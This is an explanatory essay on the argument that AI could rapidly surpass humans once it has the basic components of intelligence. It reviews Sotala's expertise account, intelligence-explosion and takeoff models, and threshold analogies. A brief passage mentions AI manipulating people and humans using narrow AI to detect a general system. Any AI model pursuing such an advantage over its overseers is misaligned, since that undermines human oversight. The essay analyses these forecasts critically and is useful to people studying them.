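# Why AI systems could quickly exceed human capabilities once the basic components of intelligence exist

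## The argument and its steps

Chess engines are computer programs that choose moves in chess, and the best of them beat every human player. The turning point came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their wins and losses against one another, Kasparov stood at 2795 at the time, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the best engines above 3600. Under the Elo formula, a gap that wide leaves Carlsen at his peak with an expected score of under two points in a hundred games. (Engines and people mostly play in separate pools, so the exact size of the gap deserves some suspicion. Its direction doesn't.)

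Chess programs have no abilities outside chess. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Deep Blue could not even play checkers. They compare such programs to animals. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can learn to do the other's work, while a human can learn to do both by watching. Researchers call systems like Deep Blue *narrow* AI. *General* AI would be able to handle unfamiliar problems across many domains, as humans can. General reasoning here means this ability, and a domain is a bounded field of tasks with its own standard of success, such as chess, competition mathematics or network security.

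Chess engines matter to a wider argument about the speed of AI progress. Its proponents hold that once machines have the basic components of intelligence (general abilities such as learning patterns, modelling what will happen, search and memory), their performance could pass the human level soon afterwards. The argument has four steps:

1. Skill rests on a limited set of general components.
2. Once machines have those components, more skill comes from inputs that developers can increase quickly: computation, data, practice and copies.
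3. Nothing makes the human level a stopping point.
4. Outperforming people in a domain takes enough ability in that domain, and does not take human-level general reasoning.

The steps come from different authors, some of them writing decades apart, and a reader can accept some while rejecting others.

### What supports the steps

The argument depends most on the claim that the basic components of intelligence are limited in number. If each field required its own separate set of skills, a machine that had mastered one field would have to start from nothing in the next. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, argues that expertise consists of just two components, learned representations of a field and the ability to run mental simulations with them.

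The standard illustration of the claim about inputs is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. It learned from records of human games and from games against itself. Sotala estimates that its various versions trained for perhaps a year in total, while Lee had been a professional since 1995. Unlike a person, a program can study many games at once. Copying adds to this advantage. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, the computing power needed to create a large model can afterwards run huge numbers of copies of it.

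Go is an easy case, though, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has objected that learning about the world requires interacting with it, which takes time however fast the processor is. Sotala answers that a learner can also get feedback from static records, by predicting what comes next and then checking. Chess players do this with grandmasters' published games, and the internet holds an enormous record of human social behaviour. He concedes that physics would probably need new experiments. So the claim about inputs looks solid for mathematics and software, but much weaker where new evidence has to come from a laboratory.

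The main reason to expect AI progress not to stall at the human level is that the limits on human brains have little to do with the limits on intelligence itself. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, brains need a great deal of energy, and nerve signals are slow: the fastest travel at about 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. It would be a strange coincidence if these constraints had left us exactly at the point where more intelligence stops being useful. Sotala adds evidence from a long-running study of exceptionally able young people. Within roughly the top 1% of the population, 32% of the most able quarter earned doctorates, against 20% of the least able quarter, and 3% against 0.4% won tenure at a leading American university. This shows that greater ability keeps bringing benefits up to the top of the human range, though only the coincidence argument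 supports extending the claim beyond it.

A program can also surpass the skill of its programmers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that if Deep Blue's programmers had typed in the move they thought best for every position, the program could not have played better than they did, and none of them was a world champion. The programmers instead wrote a search for winning moves, which found moves they would not have found themselves.

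The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made the best-known objection to this argument. Uncertainty accumulates as one predicts further ahead, so beyond some point more computation barely improves predictions, and he infers that there is a limit to how intelligent any entity can be. Sotala accepts the limit but denies that people are anywhere near it. I see nothing in Lawrence's point that places the limit at the human level, but it does mean we shouldn't conclude that intelligence can increase indefinitely just because it can exceed ours.

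Even if AI progress does not stop at human level, passing through the human range (the span of performance from a beginner to the best human) could take decades. Many proponents expect it to happen quickly because they think this range is narrow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the idea in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic: everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. His comparison is only an illustration, but researchers can measure how quickly machines pass through the human range.

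### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Chess engines are the cleanest support for the last of the four steps. They have *domain superiority*, meaning that they outperform the best people in one domain, and they have no general reasoning whatever. From there it is easy to slide between two conclusions:

- The weak conclusion: machines may pass people quickly in *some* domains.
- The strong conclusion: machines may pass people quickly in *nearly all* cognitive domains. A system that did so would be a superintelligence.

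Chess shows that a machine can outperform humans in some domains without general reasoning, but it doesn't follow that every domain is like that. Running a company or opening up a new scientific field consists largely of problems nobody has met before, and enough ability in such work may amount to general reasoning. Even if narrow methods worked everywhere, somebody would still have to build a separate system for each domain, with its own data and engineering, and a lead of 700 Elo points in chess wouldn't shorten that work.

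The strong conclusion therefore needs another premise, and there are two candidates. The first is that skill transfers between domains. If the components of intelligence are general enough, a system that is strong in ten domains needs only a little more training to become strong in an eleventh, provided that nearly every domain offers data or feedback to learn from. Such a system has general reasoning in any useful sense, so a chess engine is no longer a relevant example. The second is that a machine that outperformed people only at AI research could go on to build systems for all the remaining domains, or one general system. Either premise may be true, but a program's skill at chess is not evidence for either.

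### How current systems work

Whether the argument applies now depends on whether today's systems already have the basic components. Developers build these systems in stages. In *pretraining*, a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a billion or more adjustable numbers, receives stretches of text and predicts what comes next. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the network would give the actual continuation a slightly higher probability. This repeats across a vast body of text. The numbers come to encode grammar, chemistry and whatever else helps prediction, without anyone programming it in.

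*Reinforcement learning* usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. An automatic checker, a human judge, or a second model that imitates human judges scores the attempts, and the algorithm then makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. After this stage, many models write long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers also connect the model to *tools* such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or a set of files for notes.

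Current AI systems arguably already have every component on the list. Pretraining is pattern learning on an enormous scale, and a network plausibly needs something like a model of an experiment to predict how a description of it continues. Reinforcement learning supplies practice with feedback, while written reasoning and tools supply search and memory. If so, only the inputs are still insufficient, and developers know how to increase them.

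Doubters point out that a model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so a model that spends a month on a project does not learn from it as a new employee would. The model can keep a file of notes, but people disagree about how well notes substitute for that learning. Training also takes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which suggests that networks learn less from each example than people do. When a network answers correctly, it may have worked the problem through or matched it to something very similar in its training data, and an observer can tell which only by testing it on problems that are really new.

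Some of the disagreement is about how good a component has to be before it counts. Sotala already saw analogues of human expertise in the systems of 2016, such as networks that learned on their own which features of their data mattered, and reinforcement learners that estimated how valuable a given state of the world was. So it is easy to build some version of a component. The argument requires versions good enough that they need only more input to exceed human capabilities, and no agreed test shows when a system has reached that point. This makes the claim about components hard to refute, which its proponents should treat as a problem.

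### From Good to Sotala

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument for an explosion of machine intelligence, as the philosopher David Chalmers recounts in *The Singularity*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which Chalmers dates to 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good started from a machine that already surpassed people at every intellectual activity, so his argument doesn't show how long it would take to build one. The argument also relies on only one of the machine's abilities, which is designing machines. According to the quotations collected at organism.earth, Good thought it more probable than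 not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

To explain why progress might be sudden, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists in Chicago built layer by layer at a steady pace in 1942. The reaction began to grow by itself only when each fission triggered, on average, slightly more than one further fission (1.0006). The analogy shows that steady effort can produce an abrupt result if there is a threshold, but it doesn't show that AI research has one. Yudkowsky assumed large jumps partly because he found them probable, which is the only one of his reasons that bears on whether they will happen. He also thought the assumption was cautious and discouraged people from building AI they did not understand.

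The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its usual vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow by how long it lasts. Bostrom analysed its speed as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of competent effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise as AI neared the human level, first from new investment and then from the system's own work, and he expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. He concluded that a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of that part of the book, called the case for speed weak because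 the surpluses of unused hardware and unread text that might make improvement easy were one-off gains and had probably been used up already. If so, a fast takeoff would depend almost entirely on a huge increase in effort.

Sotala's paper, released as a preprint in 2016 and published in a journal the following year, used the psychology of expertise to study the problem. He found no practical lower bound on the time AI would need to reach superhuman capability, so he considered scenarios of days or weeks "within the range of plausibility". This result is modest because it doesn't show that the time will be short.

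### Speed, jumps and four views

People often confuse fast takeoff with discontinuity. A *discontinuity* is an advance well above the previous trend, usually measured by the number of years of past progress it equals. If chess engines had gained 50 Elo points a year for decades and a new one came out 500 points above the trend, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. A takeoff can be fast without one, since steady exponential growth with a short enough doubling time would carry machines far past the human level within a year or two. "Slow" is also relative. According to AISafety.info, even the more gradual scenarios under discussion take years, not centuries.

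Four views divide the field, and the first three give different reasons to expect fast gains. On the *expertise view*, skill in any domain rests on a few learnable components, so a machine that has them can out-practise people in one domain after another. On the *missing-piece view*, machines may lack only one last component, and adding it could make a difference like the one between chimpanzees and humans. On the *feedback view*, the speed will come from AI that does AI research, which speeds up its own progress. Defenders of the *gradual view* disagree because they think that intelligence has a great many components, that every impressive system will follow one that is nearly as good, and that putting any of these systems to use takes time.

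## The expertise view: skill in a domain rests on a few learnable components

Sotala developed the expertise view while at the Foundational Research Institute. He started from the psychology of human experts because AI research lacked what he would have preferred, a precise theory of how AI systems acquire abilities. Psychologists have some idea of what a chess master or a fire officer has that a beginner lacks, so we can ask which of those things a machine could acquire faster or in greater quantity.

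Sotala makes "more capable" precise with a definition of intelligence that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew from 70 earlier ones: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, the agent chooses an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward. Its intelligence is the reward it can collect across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Sotala takes this to mean that a more intelligent agent learns faster, needing fewer observations to predict which of its actions will bring reward. He then assumes that expertise is the same ability within a single domain. This leaves out physical dexterity, but it seems a fair assumption for chess or network security.

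### How experts decide

On this account, experts differ from beginners mainly in their *mental representations*, the structures in the mind that correspond to what a person is thinking about. The expertise researcher Anders Ericsson gives the example of the Mona Lisa. When someone mentions it, most people picture the painting, and some picture it well enough to describe the background and the eyebrows. Experts have similarly detailed representations of the situations they meet in their work.

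The psychologist Gary Klein built a model of how experts use them, which he called *recognition-primed decision-making*. It goes roughly like this:

1. The expert sees a situation and recognises it as a familiar kind, such as a typical garage fire.
2. Recognition brings other knowledge with it: which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what should happen next, and how people usually respond.
3. If the situation behaves as expected, the expert acts, without comparing a list of options.
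4. If it is unfamiliar, the expert runs a *mental simulation*, working through how things could have reached this point or what a given action would lead to.

Careful comparison of every option is more typical of beginners, who don't know which facts matter and often choose badly anyway.

In Klein's best-known case, which Sotala retells, a fire lieutenant took his crew into a one-storey house to put out a kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but this had little effect. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out. As soon as they had left, the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. In a later interview he could name what had bothered him. The water should have worked, the room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and a fire that hot should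 have been noisy, but this one was quiet.

In Klein's explanation, the lieutenant had a detailed representation of kitchen fires, and this fire violated several of the expectations it gave him. Intuition in this sense is an automatic comparison of the present situation with remembered ones, and people often can't say what triggered it. With more time, the lieutenant might have mentally simulated the fire and worked out that it had started below him. Simulation also depends on representations. For example, a firefighter can imagine lifting a trapped person by a harness, but this only helps if he knows which ways of attaching it would injure the person.

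### The conditions for learning a skill

People acquire representations by trying things and seeing what happens. Hours of practice aren't enough, because someone who never finds out whether they were right can repeat the same mistake for a whole career. In the psychologist James Shanteau's classification of professions, experienced weather forecasters, test pilots, accountants and chess masters perform well, but experienced clinical psychologists, parole officers, stock brokers and intelligence analysts don't.

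The difference seems to come from the work itself. A weather forecaster does the same task every day, uses the same criteria, and soon learns whether it rained. An intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and may never learn whether their judgement was right.

In 2009 Klein wrote a paper with Daniel Kahneman, and they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, though researchers in Kahneman's field had mostly documented how experts go wrong. The domain must have *high validity*: observable cues must reliably predict later events or the results of possible actions. The expert also needs prolonged practice in it, with quick and unambiguous feedback. Medicine and firefighting have fairly high validity, while predicting the price of a single stock or political events many years ahead has almost none. A domain can have high validity even when chance affects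 the results, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but the best moves reliably raise their chances.

These conditions apply to machines as well, because no learner can find regularities that don't exist. For example, Kahneman and Klein noted that the twentieth century would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but there seems to be no way of knowing how.

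Sotala replies that validity depends partly on the learner. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology supplied cues that forecasters could use. He thinks individual people's behaviour could become more predictable in the same way, because by 2015 fairly simple software could turn someone's Facebook "likes" into a personality profile slightly more accurate than one from a friend.

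This reply works only for domains where regularities exist and people have failed to find them. Human failure looks the same in domains with no regularities, so we can't tell from the poor record of stock brokers whether a machine would do better.

### From human experts to machines

Sotala names two components of expertise, representations and the mental simulations that use them. Both have counterparts in AI research. Some systems find patterns in data, which he equates with acquiring representations, and others build models of the world. Because the distinction appears in research on both human expertise and AI, he assumes that machine expertise will have the same two components.

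The support for that assumption is fairly thin. Sotala says nobody has offered a serious alternative account of how expertise works, which is a reason to use this one but weak evidence that it is complete. In the preprint, he gave the stronger reason that an expert's representations pick out the fewest cues needed to decide what to do, so they are in a sense optimal, and AI systems should end up with something similar. After peer review he softened this, saying that engineers design AI to run well on existing computers, not to resemble brains, so its internal models may differ from ours. His argument needs only that roughly human-like models would be enough for superhuman performance.

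If a machine had these components, exceeding human skill would be mostly a matter of quantity. It might hold more representations than a person, run larger simulations and learn from more examples at once. People are limited in all three, and Sotala argues that the limits come more from human brains than from the tasks.

### Larger simulations

Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causal factors and six transitions from one state of affairs to the next. He suspected that this limit comes from working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about at the moment.

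An expert can forecast well using only three factors. Klein described a professor who predicted fairly accurately how the Polish economy would respond to the switch from socialism to a market economy, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. His main error was about unemployment, which rose more slowly than he expected because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive plants than it had said it would be. Less expert forecasters named only inflation and unemployment, ran no simulation, and mostly followed their political leanings.

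Sotala suggests adding the government's caution as a fourth variable next time, and notes that computer models already handle thousands or tens of thousands of variables. A system that could combine that many in one flexible simulation might predict much better than a person, though he expects this to take far more computing power than the models of his day used. The Polish case only partly supports him, because even with a bigger working memory, the professor would still have needed a reason to think of the government's caution.

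Sotala notes that adding memory chips to a computer simulating a human brain would not automatically give the simulated person a larger working memory. Differences in working memory between people may come from how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, which depends more on how the brain is organised than on how much it can store. He concludes that larger simulations need better algorithms as well as better hardware.

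#### The forecasting evidence

His best evidence that better simulation would help comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run. Participants gave probabilities for questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on 1 June 2012. The project called its best performers *superforecasters*. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects they forecast.

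The project measured accuracy with the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the probability a forecaster gives to "yes", and let $x$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no":

$$B = (p-x)^2 + \big((1-p)-(1-x)\big)^2 = 2(p-x)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and completely wrong one scores 2, and answering 50% every time scores 0.5. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, so overconfidence carries a large penalty.

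The table gives the average scores that Sotala reports. The last column converts each score into the probability that someone would have to assign to the correct answer on every question to get the same score.

| Forecasters | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Other participants, end of year one | 0.37 | 57% |
| Superforecasters, end of year one | 0.25 | 65% |
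| Superforecasters, end of year two | 0.07 | 81% |

The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days before an event than the other participants were at 100 days. Luck must explain some of the gap in the first year, since the project chose its superforecasters for their results. But if they had only been lucky, they should have got worse in the second year, and they improved. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the questions changed and the later ones may have been easier.

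People often repeat the more striking claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret data. Sotala repeats it but warns that it rests on a newspaper column. An unnamed project participant told the columnist that superforecasters had done about 30% better than the analysts' average. Tetlock believes the figure, but the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it.

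Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner illustrate what the superforecasters did differently with the example of Bill Flack, who had to forecast whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Flack first checked that polonium could still be detectable after so many years. Then he listed the ways it might have got there. Israel or Arafat's Palestinian enemies could have poisoned him, or someone could have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. Every extra route made a positive test more likely. For each one, Flack asked what would have to be true, then looked for evidence.

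Sotala thinks a machine could follow the same procedure with many *streams of attention* at once. A person who reads about polonium has to stop thinking about Palestinian politics and may lose sight of the main question. A machine could start a separate process for each possibility and have a supervising process combine the results. Sotala illustrates this by adapting LIDA, a computer model of the human mind in which small programs compete to direct attention. The winner's information goes out to the rest of the system, which then selects one action. In his modified version, several competitors could pass a threshold at the same time. Each would start its own line of research and share what it learned through a common memory.

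Human teams provide a rough test of the idea. In the first year, forecasters who shared information in teams scored 0.05 to 0.10 Brier points better than individuals with similar training, and in the second year they scored 0.02 to 0.08 better. Sotala expects machines to gain more, because human teammates each have to read much of the same material and can share information only as fast as they can write and read.

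This evidence partly conflicts with the theory it is meant to support. On the expertise view, skill comes from representations of a particular domain, but the superforecasters did well in unfamiliar domains by breaking problems down and looking things up. Their success shows that the simulation component matters a great deal, but their skill seems closer to general reasoning than to anything in a chess engine.

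### Faster learning

Large simulations are useless without accurate patterns to put into them, so the argument also depends on machines learning quickly. A program can practice in parallel, as AlphaGo did, and it can also sustain close attention for longer than people can. Chess players improve most by covering up a grandmaster's next move, guessing it, and working out what they missed when they guess wrong. People find this too tiring to do all day, but Sotala suggests that a machine with enough computing power could do it with all the data it receives.

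Those advantages save time, but the machine still needs the data. Sotala argues that machines could also learn from fewer examples than people do, based on why some people learn faster than others. Child prodigies reach the level of adult professionals before adolescence, without training for as many hours. Researchers have found that prodigies tend to have high IQs, exceptional working memories and unusual attention to detail.

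In studies of children learning musical instruments, some children played a piece with far fewer errors the second time through, apparently because they remembered the first performance and could correct it. Slower learners either didn't notice their mistakes or had forgotten them by the next attempt. Children who had already learned another instrument progressed faster, probably in part because reading music no longer took up their working memory. Piano teachers work around limited working memory by having pupils practise each hand separately. A learner with a much larger working memory could presumably take on the whole piece at once.

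Sotala thinks AI could eventually absorb enormous datasets and also learn from superhumanly small ones. The second claim is speculative. He calls it "at least plausible" that developers could improve the machine equivalents of memory and attention through theoretical work and in-house experiments, but he doesn't say how. Today's language models are still far from learning from so little data.

### Why the human level is an unlikely ceiling

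This would matter little if more intelligence stopped helping at about the human level. Sotala expects sharply diminishing returns at some point, but it would be a coincidence if that point matched the limits of human biology. Besides the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals, he names two other constraints on the brain. As the number of neurons grows, the wiring between them takes up a larger share of the brain's volume, leaving less for computation. The ion channels that produce nerve signals are also somewhat unreliable. Computers have energy and wiring constraints too, but a data centre can be much larger than a brain.

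He also mentions that returns may have been diminishing all along, while remaining large enough for evolution to keep favoring bigger brains. In that case, intelligence could still improve beyond the human level, but each improvement would bring less than the one before. The coincidence argument doesn't count against this possibility.

This is why Sotala turns to the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able people identified between 1972 and 1997. Many of them are more gifted verbally than mathematically. Within the top 1%, patent rates differ as rates of doctorates and tenure do. About 1% of the general population holds a patent, compared with 3.8% of the least able quarter of the top 1%, 7.5% of the most able quarter, and 19% of a group at the level of one person in 10,000.

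These numbers are stronger evidence that ability keeps mattering near the top of the human range than of how much it matters. A university with one tenured post gives it to the best candidate, even if the runner-up is almost as good, so a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in tenure rates. Patents are less competitive, and the most able quarter is only about twice as likely as the least able quarter to hold one, compared with more than seven times as likely to have tenure. Counting patent holders also leaves out how good the inventions are.

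### The limits of prediction

Neil Lawrence's objection, that uncertainty eventually swamps any forecast, has some mathematics behind it. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting data grow roughly exponentially. If the starting error is $\varepsilon$, it grows at rate $\lambda$, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $\Delta$, then the forecast stays useful for a time

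$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Better measurement makes $\varepsilon$ smaller, but $T$ grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about 20 days. Lawrence adds that reducing the uncertainty in the model itself takes exponentially more computation. So a mind far more powerful than ours might predict only slightly further ahead.

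Sotala replies that people are nowhere near the limit, citing the superforecasters, who were more accurate than other forecasters even when predicting three times as far ahead. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. If ordinary forecasters had been close to the limit, a modest amount of extra thought could not have improved accuracy this much.

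That seems right about ordinary forecasters. But a machine would have to beat the best people, and we don't know how far superforecasters are from the limit of what can be predicted. A Brier score of 0.07 leaves little room for improvement on questions of that kind. A much better forecaster would have to show its advantage on harder questions or over longer periods, but Tetlock and Gardner report that accuracy on geopolitical events falls towards chance three to five years ahead.

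His other reply is better because it doesn't require long-range prediction. In most games, expert players can't work out a winning strategy from the first move, but they beat beginners by responding better as the game develops. A machine could likewise do without a master plan if it adapted to events faster than people did. Superforecasters have shown no ability to predict rare shocks like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Tetlock and Gardner argue that these forecasters could have answered the questions that came next, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. Lawrence's limit applies to both sides in any contest, so the side that makes better short-range decisions still has the advantage.

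### Interaction, data and hardware

Hibbard's objection about interaction is part of his broader argument that explosive growth in intelligence is unlikely. Following the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, he treats intelligence as a function of both knowledge and computing resources. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall's reply to Bostrom, makes a similar argument. If Hibbard and Benthall are right, a program can't become much more intelligent just by rewriting its own code, because that doesn't give it new facts about the world or more processors.

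Sotala suggests that an AI could get data from existing records. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents. To learn social skills, a machine could test its predictions against videos, forums, email lists and the published psychology literature. It would have to find, download and process this material, but it wouldn't have to wait for conversations to happen.

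This answer has a gap, because records cover only the actions people actually took and what happened afterward. A system could learn from them how negotiations go when humans run them, and get very good at predicting the next offer. It would have much less evidence about tactics nobody has tried, and surpassing the best negotiators may depend on such tactics. In chess, the program can play a strange move and see who wins. Records are also least helpful in domains where human experts do poorly because they lack feedback. An archive of intelligence reports contains few outcomes to learn from if nobody ever found out which reports were correct.

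But Sotala suggests that a machine could get enough capability from the easiest domains alone, such as mathematics and software security.

He concedes more about hardware. Larger simulations, parallel attention and parallel practice all need computing power, so a shortage could hold the AI back. He proposes that the AI specialise early in mathematics, programming and theoretical computer science, then write more efficient algorithms for the hardware it has. He considers mathematics a promising place to start because the theorem-proving programs of the time could identify valid steps but not which ones were worth taking, and a system that had learned from a large library of proofs might supply the missing intuition.

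This may well work, but it depends not only on expertise but also on AI improving AI by enough to make up for scarce hardware.

### How much this says about speed

Sotala revised the preprint for the journal after peer review, keeping most of the evidence but weakening the conclusions. The revised manuscript omits the preprint's boldest claims, about the missing lower bound and the scenarios of days or weeks. It also omits a passage that credited AlphaGo with learning twenty times faster than Lee Sedol, and the suggestion that AI might master domains too hard for people. Sotala still sees a "reasonable chance" that AI could substantially outperform humans in many domains, and states that rapid development "cannot be ruled out".

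The change was a good one, because failing to find a lower bound, the least time that something could take, doesn't rule out a very long time. In the 1950s nobody could have proved that commercial fusion power was more than ten years away, and there is still no commercial fusion plant. Neither version contains an upper bound, which Sotala would have needed to show that the time would be short. That would require some reason to think that a particular amount of work, at a particular pace, would be enough.

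More usefully, Sotala writes in the revised manuscript that progress beyond the human level would depend on how quickly better algorithms and hardware arrived. It could be very fast if the system needed only larger simulations and more streams of attention, but this reason for expecting speed would disappear if the system needed really new ideas, beyond those that had brought it to the human level. We can't tell which of these is true from the psychology of expertise, which covers what human experts have, and perhaps why machines could have more of it, but not how hard the remaining engineering is.

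The same limitation affects how far the view extends across domains. Much expertise research comes from fields with clear standards and strong competition, such as chess, music and sport. Ericsson himself said that his work on *deliberate practice* (structured training with expert feedback) doesn't carry over to managers, teachers or engineers, because those jobs have no objective measure of performance. Sotala observes that fields with clear standards were also basically the only ones that the AI methods of his day could master. In such fields, he adds, general intelligence eventually stops mattering much, because experts can rely on specialised representations. He considered this irrelevant to his argument because he was interested in domains that do require general intelligence, but it is some of the most relevant material in his paper for the claim that machines can outperform people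 *without* reasoning as generally.

Superiority in a few well-chosen domains might still matter a great deal. Sotala's preprint describes AI outperforming humans in "crucial domains", which the revised manuscript changes to "many". How much a system could achieve this way depends on what tools everyone else has by then. Sotala points out that a world able to build general AI will already have sophisticated narrow AI, and people could use some of it to detect a general system and respond to it. Tools for profiling and manipulating people would probably be in use too, so a general system with the same skills would have less of an advantage. He left open how all this affects his argument.

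## The missing-piece view: one last component could make the difference

Sotala's account of expertise left open how much engineering separates a human-level machine from a superhuman one. On the missing-piece view, it may be very little. An AI system could have almost everything it needs and still perform poorly because one component is absent or too weak. Once developers supplied or strengthened that component, the system's ability would rise sharply. A system that lacks one component can look about as unimpressive as one that lacks ten, so developers might get little warning before the rise.

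### Humans and chimpanzees

The main evidence comes from human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set it out in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human and chimpanzee brains are much alike. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra module for engineering. The wiring differs somewhat and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger, a size they reached through many small steps. Yet humans have been to the moon, which is far beyond anything chimpanzees have done.

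Yudkowsky and Soares infer that our ancestors crossed at least one threshold, where a little more of the same ingredients produced a very different result. They don't claim to know which ingredient mattered. It may have been communication, the grasp of abstract concepts that made communication worth having, or a mixture of abilities that each had to be good enough before the combination worked.

They think AI could be in a similar position. Poor long-term memory or an inability to keep learning may be holding today's systems back, and fixing that might make everything else work much better. Language and science are less likely to act as thresholds for AI, because language models had some knowledge of both from the start.

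If size alone made the difference between chimpanzees and humans, as the simplest version of the argument holds, any threshold must lie at a particular size that AI had not reached by GPT-4. The threefold or fourfold increase from a chimpanzee brain to a human one would be a small step for AI developers. *If Anyone Builds It* puts GPT-2 at 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which came four years later and had about 1,200 times as many. That equals five or six such increases in a row, and none of them produced a superintelligence.

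Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody knows where the next threshold lies. One more such increase might be enough to cross it, or AI might need a new architecture and a decade of research. The comparison is therefore some evidence that thresholds exist, but it doesn't help us estimate how far away the next one is.

### What evolution was selecting for

The usual reply is that evolution had not been selecting for skill at science and technology. The research group AI Impacts makes this point in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of arguments for sudden progress toward AGI (artificial general intelligence). Evolution favoured animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term. By that standard, it is unclear that humans were further ahead of earlier hominids than those hominids were of other animals. The leap appears when we measure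 science and technology. If evolution had selected for those skills, AI Impacts suggests, creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains might have had humanlike abilities in a somewhat weaker form.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a fuller version in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which he and Yudkowsky later debated. He argued that evolution doesn't select for skills that will matter only to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation even when their group gains a great deal. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage. If an easy change made their systems much more useful, they would probably make it early, and the systems' abilities would improve more steadily than our ancestors' did.

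This is a good reply, but it assumes that developers look in the right places. They can only choose among the changes they think of trying, and a whole field can neglect a good idea for years. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, still received little attention as late as 2012. If researchers overlook a simple improvement for long enough, they may have much better hardware and much more data by the time they find it, so it will make a larger difference.

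A thought experiment separates the two possibilities. Suppose someone bred monkeys for many generations, selecting those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. If their abilities rose steadily, Christiano would be right that the human leap came from what evolution happened to select for. If they improved little for a long time and then advanced rapidly, the threshold would lie in intelligence itself. Nobody can run the experiment, and informed people disagree about what it would show.

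#### Culture

AI Impacts also doubts that superior individual minds explain human success. Much of that success may come from groups, through innovations such as language. A person who grew up alone would not invent the wheel, let alone the rocket. On this account, humans differ from chimpanzees largely in accumulated knowledge, and a language model receives an enormous amount of that knowledge in pretraining.

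But culture can have a threshold of its own. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, and the skill is lost at the first failure. The average number of attempts, including the one that fails, is

$$L = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

At 50% accuracy the chain lasts two attempts on average. At 90% it lasts ten, at 95% twenty, and at 99% a hundred. A modest improvement in individual learning can therefore keep a skill from dying out before someone improves it. So even if culture explains most of our success, small changes in individual brains may have triggered it.

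It is less clear that AI still has to cross this threshold. Software can be copied exactly, so AI systems don't lose skills through bad copying. They have more trouble acquiring new knowledge as they work and keeping it, which is why continual learning is so often suggested as the missing piece.

### How small improvements produce large effects

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate thresholds with a nuclear chain reaction, an analogy that Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter had already applied to self-improving AI. Let $k$ be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. After $n$ generations, 1,000 neutrons become an average of $1000k^n$. After 1,000 generations, that average is 0.04 if $k$ is 0.99, but about 21 million if $k$ is 1.01. The physics of each collision is the same in both cases, but the second has slightly more uranium.

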